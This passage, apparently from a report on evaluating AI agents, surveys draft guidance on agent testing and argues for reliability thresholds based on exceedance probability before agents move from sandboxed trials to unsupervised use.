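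Official guidance on agents is less developed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on draft practices for testing language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cited its researchers' findings on agent reliability and argued that accuracy alone is not enough. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excluded agents from the scope of its own best-practice document because they raise further questions, including reliability. It refers evaluators to the NIST draft, to Rabanser and colleagues, and to a protocol from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents.

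Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores an agent must reach before it moves from a sandboxed trial to live use, with higher minimums for more autonomous agents. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

A limit on exceedance probability fits this kind of rule well. A programmer who reviews everything might accept a system that leaves up to 10% of tasks unsolved after 100 attempts. Beta(0.5, 0.5) meets that limit because it leaves 5.6% unsolved, while Beta(2.5, 1500) leaves 85% unsolved. The finite-variance criterion would reject the first and accept the second. For an unattended service, the limit might be 0.1%, which only Beta(2.5, 2.5) would meet among the four populations in the table.
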